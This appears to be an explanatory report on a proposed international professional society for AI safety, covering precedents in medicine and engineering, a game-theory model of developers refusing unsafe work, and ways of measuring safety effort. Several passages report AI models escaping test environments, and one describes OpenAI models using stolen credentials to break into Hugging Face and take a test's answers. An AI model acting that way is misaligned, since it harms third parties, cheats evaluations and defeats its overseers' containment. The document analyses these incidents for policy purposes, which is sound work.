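# An international professional society for AI safety: proposed functions, precedents in engineering and medicine, and what such bodies have achieved

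## What a professional society is and how its effects can be judged

An international professional society for AI safety is a proposed organisation for the people who build and study AI systems. It would be modelled on the societies that engineers and doctors founded in the nineteenth century. AI safety means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Supporters want the society to monitor how much effort goes into safety, set standards for risk analysis, build a culture of responsibility and lobby for research funding. One membership body for the field, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, was founded in 2024.

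Such a society would have no legal power over anyone. The case for it depends on what similar bodies have changed without that power, so it matters which bodies count as similar and what counts as a change.

A professional society is a voluntary body of individual practitioners that holds meetings, publishes, sets norms and speaks for a field. The UK's Science Council sets a stricter definition in *Our definition of a Professional Body* (2017), which requires that members practise the profession and that the organisation oversee their knowledge, skills, conduct and practice. The Science Council's rules (2026) also require the body to be independent, serve the public as well as its members, run a code of conduct with disciplinary procedures, and concern itself with training. A society that only runs a conference and a journal therefore meets the first definition but not the Science Council's.

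Six other kinds of organisation do neighbouring work, and people often confuse them with professional societies.

| Kind of body | Members | Where its authority comes from | What it can do to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional society | Individual practitioners who choose to join | Members' consent and its own reputation | Criticise anyone; suspend or expel a member |
| Licensing body | A board that keeps a register of practitioners | Legislation | Refuse or remove the right to practise |
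| Trade association | Companies | Agreement among the companies, and their fees | Exclude a company |
| Union | Employees | Members' readiness to withhold their labour, and labour law | Call a strike against an employer; expel a member |
| Standards organisation | National standards bodies, companies or experts | Buyers, insurers and legislators who adopt its documents | Usually nothing directly; a customer or a court may act |
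| Government agency | None; it has staff | Legislation | Fine, prosecute or block a product, where the law allows |
| Intergovernmental scientific panel | Governments, which put forward experts | A mandate from governments, and the standing of its scientists | Publish its findings |

The row for government agencies describes powers that several legislatures now want to create for regulating AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US proposals, one still a discussion draft, for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australia's government has announced a regulator with "significant penalties" that would work beside an existing safety institute, which supplies technical expertise. A professional society could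 offer the same expertise as the institute but could not do the regulator's job.

### Hard cases

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association rather than a professional society, because its members are firms. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the nonprofit in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It identifies good practice, supports research and helps its members share information, as a professional society might. But the member firms fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. An engineer at one of these firms takes part as an employee and has no vote of their own. The Forum's US tax status, 501(c)(6), does not show which kind of body it is, since American professional associations commonly have the same status.

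Unusually for a trade association, it says it does not lobby, but it does serve its members' commercial interests. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used it to share information about Chinese competitors who were training cheap imitations on the outputs of American models, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. There is a safety argument for this, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies were also losing money.

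Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But US law obliges most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and expulsion can put a firm out of business, whereas the AI companies have not said how their authority would enforce anything. Unless a law makes membership compulsory, it would be a trade association that writes standards.

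A body's membership also affects what it may lawfully agree to do. Competing companies risk breaking antitrust law if they jointly decide to hold back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for a narrow waiver so that frontier companies could coordinate on safety, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A society of individuals is less open to that charge, but could still face it if its members act for their employers.

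In October 2023, Suleyman, Cuéllar and five colleagues, including Amodei and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Under *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), experts from around the world would regularly assess what AI systems can do, where their abilities are heading and what risks follow. The panel would at first only find facts, and it would avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy. Its members would be experts, as in a professional society, but they would join to inform governments and the public rather than to advance or police their own profession. That puts the proposal closest to the intergovernmental scientific panel, although governments are the IPCC's members, whereas Suleyman and colleagues stressed independence from political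 interference and left the panel's governance for later discussion.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible institutions into four models: an expert commission like the IPCC, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. None is a membership body of individual practitioners. A professional society would be a fifth model, and a much weaker institution than the standards organisation.

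A society that anyone can join can hold meetings, publish and issue statements like any other. But some of its members will be students, campaigners or curious outsiders, so it does not meet the Science Council's definition and cannot claim that its statements are the view of practitioners. Many societies address this by having an open grade of membership for supporters and a qualified grade for people who can show training and experience. It seems fair to call such a body a professional society if the qualified members elect the leadership, but if everyone votes equally, it is closer to an advocacy group with expert members.

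### What a society can do without legal power

A society without legal power has admission, publication, training, standards, public statements and expulsion to work with. They differ a good deal in strength.

Admission gives a member a credential, which is worth something only if the society turns some people away. Publication reaches more people but may change little. In a Canadian trial with 76 physicians at 16 community hospitals, one group received a mailed guideline on births after an earlier caesarean section, with a short letter urging them to follow it. Respected local colleagues taught the guideline to another group and followed up with them. The second group's rate of vaginal births was significantly higher, according to the systematic review *Clinician-centred interventions to increase vaginal birth after caesarean section (VBAC)*. Although the trial dates from the late 1980s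 and concerns one decision in one specialty, it compares publication with training directly.

A professional society's standards can acquire the force of law when governments adopt them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had over 90,000 members by 1982 and wrote codes for many areas of engineering, including boilers. The codes were only advisory, but federal regulations and state and local laws incorporated many of them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). Inspectors and courts outside the society's control could then enforce those codes against engineers who ignored them.

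Public statements are the only way a professional society can reach companies and governments as well as its members. They cost almost nothing to make, and their effect depends on whether the audience believes the society speaks for its field.

Expulsion sounds like the strongest of the six, and two American court cases give some idea of its effects. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons suspended Donald Austin for six months over his paid expert testimony against a fellow member. Posner (2001), in *Donald C. Austin v. American Association of Neurological Surgeons*, wrote for the appeals court that Austin continued to practise neurosurgery and to testify, but his income from testimony fell from more than $220,000 a year to about $77,000. Austin had mentioned his membership in court because it made him more believable. The suspension harmed the part of his career in which other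 people relied on the credential, but did not affect the rest.

Easterbrook (2014), in *Patrick Brandner v. American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons*, drew the contrast with licensing. A lawyer suspended from the bar cannot practise at all, while Brandner's one-year suspension from a voluntary academy would not affect his medical licence. Brandner predicted that the suspension would ruin him, but the judge found no evidence in the record of what had happened to other suspended members' incomes, and Brandner had cited no published study. Austin's loss of about 65 percent of his sideline income is therefore a single case and should not be treated as typical.

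A society's power to expel is also limited because members can try to resign first. Austin offered to resign when the charges arrived, but the association refused to accept his resignation until it had finished the disciplinary case (Bucklo, 2000, *Austin v. American Ass'n of Neurological Surgeons*). It had no such power over surgeons who had never joined. An AI society would start from a weaker position than the neurosurgeons' association did, because no court, employer or customer yet relies on membership in one, and an expelled engineer would lose very little.

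### Activity and outcome

Societies tend to report activity, such as members enrolled, meetings held and guidelines issued. An outcome is a change in what the society exists to improve. Medicine has a useful intermediate step between the two. The table *A framework for the evaluation of clinical practice guidelines* separates process (whether doctors know the guideline and comply with it), impact (whether the number of caesareans or laboratory tests changed) and patient outcome (illness, deaths and readmissions).

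Professionals can know of a recommendation, agree with it and report following it while their practice changes little, so surveys alone can overstate its effect. In the 1980s a nationally endorsed statement urged Canadian obstetricians to perform fewer caesareans. In surveys in Ontario, 87 to 94 percent of obstetricians knew of it, over 80 percent agreed with it, and a third said they had changed their practice. But their attitudes had matched the recommendations before the statement came out, and hospital discharge records showed only a slight change in the upward trend in caesareans.

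For AI, the equivalents might be how many engineers know a risk-analysis standard, how many releases a company delays or alters because of one, and how many serious incidents follow. Incident counts are the hardest to use because the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, so a society cannot show that it has reduced their number. An evaluator will mostly have to measure changes to releases and argue separately that these changes affect the harms.

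Even a real improvement in outcomes may owe nothing to the society, and there are three common ways to be fooled.

If newer models follow instructions more reliably, incidents will fall whether or not anyone has founded a society. Advances in technology can also hide an organization's benefits. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had broken out of test environments. The models of 2023 could do far less on their own, so these breakouts do not show that the Frontier Model Forum achieved nothing.

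A society's members may be safer than non-members because safer people choose to join. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum admits only firms that show they have safety reviews capable of delaying or suspending a release. Its members would therefore look more careful than other companies even if the Forum did nothing after admitting them.

Developers may follow a society's recommendations because the law requires it. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, as Engadget notes in *New York will independently test AI models*. A society that recommended both in 2026 could point to excellent compliance a year later, even if its recommendations had no effect.

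The three can hide a lot. Suppose a society publishes a testing guideline, and an evaluator counts serious incidents per 100 releases of AI products.

| | Before the society | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that joined | 10 | 4 |
| Teams that never joined | 20 | 10 |

Suppose the society's members have 4 incidents per 100 releases and outsiders have 10. The society could report that its members have 60 percent fewer incidents, but the teams that joined already had half the outsiders' rate before it existed. It could also report that its members' own rate fell by 60 percent, from 10 to 4. Over the same years, though, better tools halved the outsiders' rate, and the same halving would have brought the members' rate to 5 without the society. That leaves a reduction of one incident per 100 releases that better tools don't explain. Now suppose that half of the members' releases, and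 almost none of the outsiders', took place in a country that made testing compulsory. If the members' rate is 3 there and 5 elsewhere, the rate elsewhere is what better tools alone would predict, which leaves no reduction to attribute to the society's guideline.

This calculation assumes that better tools cut everyone's incidents by the same proportion. If they instead removed the same number from everyone, 10 per 100 releases, the members should have reached zero from the tools alone, and the society would seem to have done harm. An evaluator should choose the assumption before seeing the results or, better, remove the need for it by introducing the guideline to randomly chosen teams first, as the Canadian researchers were able to do with hospitals.

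The comparison can also understate the society's effect. Outsiders may follow the guideline too, which lowers their rate. And if the compulsory tests were based on the society's own standard, as boiler law was based on the mechanical engineers' codes, the society deserves some of the credit for the law. To claim that credit, it would need to show that legislators used its text and would not have written much the same rule without it.

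## The argument for an AI safety society and the proposals made

The case for a professional society for AI safety runs roughly as follows.

1. Competition makes AI companies spend less on safety than would be best for everyone.
2. An employee who objects to unsafe work achieves little, because the company can find someone else to do it.
3. If everyone able to do the work shared a professional norm against it, the company would have nobody else to turn to.
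4. A professional society can create such a norm and uphold it.
5. Enough of the people whose refusal would matter would join.

The claims about competition and replacement, and the claim that people would join a society, are based partly on events at AI companies. The claims that a norm protects objectors and that a society can uphold such a norm come almost entirely from medicine and engineering.

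### Competition and the lone objector

A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit. This makes safety what economists call a public good, and Ho and colleagues note that it may be underfunded by default. This argument is theoretical, and the evidence from AI companies is less direct.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh said that basic measures, such as isolating the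 test environment and giving models fewer permissions, could have prevented some of the year's breaches (reported in Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة*, 2026).

Companies that skip such cheap precautions are probably spending too little on safety, but competition may not be the reason. According to bdnews24 (2026), Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, which can happen without competitive pressure.

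The companies' own staff provide better evidence about competition. In the same month, employees of frontier AI companies asked for the tools to slow AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company that could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors would have less need of such tools. The letter is about speed rather than spending, but pressure to move fast also discourages safety testing, which takes time.

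Employers sometimes dismiss people who object. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, according to the online publication Obsolete. Google had given way in an earlier dispute, when many of its employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. The company did not renew the contract in 2019, but Palantir then took it, so the work continued. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that one company's code of conduct does society little good if bad practices carry on elsewhere.

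These cases don't show that companies can easily replace their best researchers, who are scarce. A top researcher's threat to leave probably carries more weight than an average employee's.

### The developer's dilemma

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, explain why developers who want to do the right thing often don't. They define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals refrain because it would harm them too much. In their account, society wants ethical AI, and the company wants profit and survival in its market. The developer, as a member of society, also wants ethical AI but wants above all to stay employed.

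Strümke and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool whose developers discover that it discriminates against minorities. Removing the bias may make the tool perform worse. The developers tell management, which may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The researchers based the example on developers who had approached them at conferences, often asking whether to risk their jobs over such work.

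The paper ranks the parties' interests without putting numbers on them, but invented numbers make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, can each finish the hiring tool alone. Each values keeping their job at 10 and a fair tool at 4. The employer gains 10 from selling the biased tool now, 6 from fixing it before selling it, and nothing if there is no tool. It loses 1 if it replaces a developer.

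| | Ben builds the biased tool | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana builds the biased tool | Ana 10, Ben 10, employer 10 | Ana 10, Ben 0, employer 9 |
| Ana refuses | Ana 0, Ben 10, employer 9 | Ana 14, Ben 14, employer 6 |

If Ana alone refuses, the employer can get 9 by replacing her or 6 by fixing the tool, so it replaces her. She loses her job and the biased tool goes on sale anyway. If both refuse, the employer has nobody to build the biased tool, so it fixes the tool and gets 6. Ana and Ben keep their jobs and get the fair tool they wanted.

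Ana's decision therefore depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to refuse. Building the tool gives her 10 whatever he does. Refusing gives her 14 if he refuses too and nothing if he doesn't, so she should refuse only if she thinks his chance of refusing is above 10/14, or about 71 percent. With ten possible replacements deciding independently, all ten would have to refuse, and each would need to be about 97 percent likely to do so. Valuing a fair tool as highly as her job would lower that figure only to about 93 percent.

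A professional norm would change what Ana expects of Ben. It would work without punishment, because once each trusts the other to refuse, refusing is the better choice for both. A conditional pledge would help for the same reason. If Ana promises to refuse only when Ben makes the same promise, she gets 14 if he signs and 10 if he doesn't, so she never ends up with nothing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests surveying employees of frontier companies on whether they would publicly sign some version of a conditional pledge, as a step towards a coordinated work stoppage.

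But trust is not enough if the employer offers a bonus worth 6 to a developer who builds the tool when the other refuses. Ana now gets 16 by building and 14 by refusing, even if she is certain that Ben will refuse. Both will build the tool, although both would be better off if neither did. To prevent this, the norm now needs a penalty greater than 2. Expulsion from a society that no employer cares about would barely affect Ana, whereas without a compulsory licence she would lose her job and get 6 instead of 16.

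Strümke and colleagues can be read as arguing for licensing rather than for a voluntary society. They want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems, and developers would lose it for unethical work. National organisations would keep registers of developers and write the professional code. A voluntary society could supply the code and some of the trust, but it could not take away a developer's licence. Sharma (2025) also favours turning AI engineering into a profession.

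Strümke and colleagues think companies face the same dilemma as developers, since a company that takes on the cost of ethical development alone may lose out to competitors that do not. They argue that solving the developers' dilemma would also solve the companies', because no company could compete by unethical means if nobody would do the work. But this requires the norm to cover the developers at every competing company, including those abroad. They want regulation alongside the profession but do not think new laws would be enough on their own, because legislation arrives after harmful practices have become customary and because banning everything open to misuse would hurt small firms more than large ones.

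They cite doctors as evidence that a norm protects objectors, saying that doctors can refuse unethical orders without fear because the public knows the medical code. They concede that this system is not foolproof and that professional codes may have less effect than they believe. They cite no study of how often doctors refuse an employer's order or what happens to those who do.

A newer difficulty is that Ana's replacement may be an AI system. *Pacing the Frontier* opens by observing that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, an employer could give Ana's work to an AI system, and an agreement among human developers would no longer leave the employer short of labour. The norm would then have to govern what people allow AI systems to build, and only the people who direct those systems could uphold it.

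### Can a society uphold the norm?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, already has a code of ethics that makes the public good "the paramount consideration". Writing such a code is easier than establishing whether it changes what people do.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives four reasons to doubt that what worked in medicine will work in AI:

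- **Common aims.** Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no patient, and they and their companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
- **Professional history.** Doctors have argued for centuries about what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines with different traditions, and they have no comparable account of a good developer.
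- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees, accreditation and precedents help doctors turn principles into daily practice. AI developers have to interpret words such as "fairness", on which reasonable people disagree, largely as they see fit.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the right to practise. The big computing societies can only expel a member, who can go on working.

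Mittelstadt also cites evidence on whether codes of ethics change behaviour. In one study, the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest computing societies, had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where they were part of an organisation's culture and someone actively enforced them. This is a serious problem for a voluntary society, which can enforce very little and does not run the organisations where its members work.

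The objection about history is the easiest to answer, because professional standards start out as crude minimum rules and develop over time, as an article in Lawfare points out. Medicine and law have enforceable standards even though their practitioners regard their work as partly an art. Mittelstadt's own account of medicine fits this pattern. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and the Nuremberg Code on human experiments followed a century later, after Nazi atrocities. AI's lack of history is therefore no reason to delay, though it is a reason to expect slow progress. Strümke and colleagues want the profession in place before a crisis forces its creation.

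A society for AI safety has an advantage in methods over one for AI ethics in general. People disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair, but they would mostly agree on whether a model has escaped from its test environment. Engineers can write specific rules about network access and permissions and check whether a team has followed them. The advantage shrinks where safety also involves disputed values, such as in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

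The other two objections are harder to meet. A code can name the public in place of the patient, as AAAI's does, but a patient usually knows which doctor to complain about, whereas Mittelstadt notes that problems in AI systems can rarely be traced to one team member or decision. On accountability, Strümke and colleagues reply that the present lack of sanctions should be changed, and Mittelstadt partly agrees. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but also wants attention to shift from individual professionals to the companies that employ them, because employers will always constrain what their developers can do. He objects to relying on principles alone, so his argument is strong against a society that only publishes a code but much weaker against one whose standards a licensing body or regulator enforces.

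Antitrust law restrains professional societies as well as competing companies. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, arguing that very low bids would tempt engineers into inferior and dangerous work. The US government sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the society. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) discusses the case. The Court has sometimes suggested treating professional standards more leniently than other agreements between competitors. A published standard for containing AI models seems fairly safe legally. A rule that no member may build a certain product, which is what the argument about Ana and Ben calls for, looks more like a boycott, and boycotts are usually illegal outright.

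### Who would join?

AI researchers have long been willing to sign open letters and statements of principle. More than 8,000 people signed an early open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The signatories gave up almost nothing by signing, and few worked for today's frontier companies.

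*Pacing the Frontier* is a better test because its signatories do work there. When the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on 28 July 2026, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They were cautious even though two of the employers endorsed the letter, and an anonymous signature would not help Ana, who needs to know what Ben will do. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (Andrias, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff in the UK had gone further in May by deciding to form a union, which can call a strike, partly because they were concerned that the company was supplying AI tools to militaries.

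The companies employ many thousands of people, and a refusal would need nearly all of them to take part. The signatures fall far short of that. A society with a few hundred respected members could still count safety researchers, draft a standard or ask a government for money. These more modest functions do not depend on the argument about replaceable employees, and they may be the better reason to found a society. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI already offers a place to try them.

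### Who has proposed the four functions

The four functions come from different proposals, most of whose backers had another kind of body in mind.

Of the proposed functions, monitoring safety effort has the least existing work to build on. The closest is the AI Safety Index, a comparison of companies whose summer 2026 edition features in the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). The institute is an advocacy group, and the index grades individual companies rather than adding up the money, people and computing power that the whole field devotes to safety.

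Standards for risk analysis have more prominent backers. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the US government help launch a standards body to develop benchmarks for AI risk (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for boards that set standards for auditing AI, and for audits that cover the whole development process rather than just the finished product.

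The proposals for a culture of responsibility come closest to what a professional society does. *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, from BCS, the British computing society, asks for professional standards in AI jobs and a code of conduct. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code for safety researchers. It responds to an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had outsized influence on policy. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their work and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. A safety society would probably recruit its first members from this community, so it would need such rules to avoid becoming a closed group.

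In 2024, a group of scientists including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for global AI safety and verification funds to support research (Fortune, 2024). *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had already proposed a body that would increase the incentives for safety research and fund a dedicated laboratory. That body would also be a regulator, with the power to approve AI projects and ban attempts to build superintelligence. Both proposals were for institutions that could fund research themselves, whereas a professional society could only ask others to fund it.

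### The evaluators' consortium and the scientists' letter

Two proposals for international bodies overlap with these functions but would not create a society of individuals.

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a consortium of AI developers and the outside organisations that test their models. They listed six such evaluators as of September 2023, including Apollo Research and the RAND Corporation. The evaluators working with frontier companies appeared to look only at extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to neglect slower harms to society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also thought the evaluators were too alike and not independent enough, and that nobody was directing their effort where it was most useful. The consortium would coordinate evaluations, produce standards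 and help organise a response when a test revealed a danger.

A consortium would have organisations as members, making it a cross between a trade association and a standards organisation. Individual developers would have no vote, as in the Frontier Model Forum, and the consortium would do nothing about their fear of being replaced. But companies control access to their models, so a consortium that includes them could arrange tests that a society of individuals could only request.

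In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). By then the escapes at Anthropic, Google and Meta had also led to break-ins at outside organisations, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. The signatories recommended that organisations keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default. They also called for an international body, set up in consultation with governments, to standardise safe ways of giving models more access and keep a register of containment failures. Organisations would have to report every security incident involving such a failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

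Walsh, who signed the letter, compared the idea to the study of aviation accidents, from which the whole industry learns. The proposed body would differ from a professional society, which could register only what its members chose to disclose. A member who reported an employer's failure without permission might lose their job. If companies had to report failures, employees would not face that choice. The letter has no legal force and does not specify who would make companies comply. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which had no formal enforcement mechanism. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a separate "technology stability board" that would handle model testing and release as well as incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

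The campaign for the body looked more like a professional society than the body would, because individual experts, most of them academics, agreed on a statement of good practice and signed it. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, told BetaKit that they drafted it after talking to people in both AI and security. Since they did this without a society, a society would have to offer something more, such as staff to revise the advice as models change and to check which companies have followed it.

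## Monitoring how much effort goes into safety

If competition leads AI companies to neglect safety, a society could start by measuring the extent of the problem. It could publish how much each company and the whole field put into safety each year, much as the American Society of Civil Engineers grades American infrastructure in its report card. This is difficult because the choice of what to count can change a company's figure more than tenfold, and the companies hold most of the data.

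### What to count

Safety effort means the people, money, computing power and time that go into making AI safe, in total or as a share of all AI work. In practice, observers use four measures.

| Measure | What an observer counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Full-time equivalents whose main job is safety | People who do safety work under another job title, and how much computing power each person gets |
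| Spending | Salaries, grants and equipment bought for safety | Whether the money bought anything useful |
| Computing power | The part of a company's chip time that goes to safety work | Work that needs few chips, such as planning for emergencies |
| Share of publications | Safety papers as a fraction of all papers | Unpublished work, and differences in size and quality between papers |

The total effort spent on safety and its share of all effort can move in opposite directions. If a company doubles its safety team while its whole staff grows fourfold, the team's share of the staff halves. The total matters more if a safety problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, while the share matters more if every advance in capabilities brings new safety problems.

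The definition of safety work matters even more than the choice of measure. Take an invented company with 2,000 technical staff.

| Work | Staff | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Research on keeping future models under human control | 60 | 1% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 1% |
| Filters against misuse of current products | 200 | 6% |
| Security of the company's systems and models | 200 | 0% |
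| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 300 | 12% |
| All of the above | 800 | 20% |

The company could truthfully publish any of four figures for the share of its resources devoted to safety. Under a narrow definition, which includes only research on future models, the share is 3 percent of technical staff or 1 percent of computing power. Under a wide definition, it is 40 percent of technical staff or 20 percent of computing power.

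The 300 people in the last group are the hardest to classify, because a model that follows instructions is safer and also sells better. If the company leaves them out one year and includes them the next, its safety share rises from 25 to 40 percent although nobody's work has changed. Outsiders can't observe which work a company would drop if it cared only about profit, so they can't limit the count to that work. It seems better to publish the separate rows, keep them the same from year to year, and let readers add them up.

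### What the counts show so far

By one count, about 620 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety at 68 active organisations in September 2025, and about 490 worked on governance, policy and advocacy at another 45. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The compiler found the organisations by searching the web, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites.

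These totals are rough. The count listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and it omits many university groups and Chinese institutes. The field has clearly grown, but the true total could be hundreds higher.

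The size of the field also depends on who counts as working in it. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Including them all would roughly triple the 2025 total, but a fellowship is temporary and many fellows will go on to other work.

Papers are easier to count because they are public. Of the 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019, a language model classified 2,328 as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts.

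| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as fairness or factual accuracy, is fuzzy, so the trend in safety's share of papers is more reliable than its level. A twenty-five-fold rise is hard to explain by misclassification alone, though some researchers may have begun labelling the same work as safety once the topic became fashionable. Even so, safety papers increased by only about 900 a year between 2023 and 2026, while other papers increased by about 4,500 a year.

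The paper count also shows a weakness in the headcount, because most of the growth in papers has come from people whom a list of safety organisations would leave out. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 that could be checked did.

A high total can hide a neglected topic. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, 34 are on scheming and deception by models, and nine are on methods for controlling a model that may be working against its developers. A good deal of work in these newer areas is not presented at conferences and often appears in blog posts and company reports instead. A society whose members know the field could judge whether nine papers is too few.

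The share of safety work in the companies' own publications is less certain. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the analysis counts a short post the same as a year-long project, and Anthropic may have begun to publicise its products more. Staff numbers would resolve the question, but Anthropic doesn't publish them.

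Funding is the least visible measure of safety effort. The biggest recent pledge is from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, which has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. AI resilience includes safety research, independent testing and industry standards, but the pledge has no separate figure for any of them. Other charitable funding appears to be very concentrated. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, is thanked 120 times in safety papers, and the next most frequent charitable funder is thanked ten times.

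In May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in Science by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, called on big technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. It estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were then about safety. Days earlier, OpenAI had disbanded a safety team that it had promised in 2023 would get 20 percent of its computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received it.

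No frontier company is known to have adopted the target of a third. The safety share of conference papers has risen a lot since the article appeared, but it was already rising, and ChatGPT's success had by then drawn many more researchers to language models and their faults. Nobody could have checked whether a company met the target without published budgets or an agreed definition. The hypothetical company above would meet it under the wide definition of safety staff but fall short of it by a factor of eleven under the narrow one.

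### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as outside testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is 4.0.

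| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
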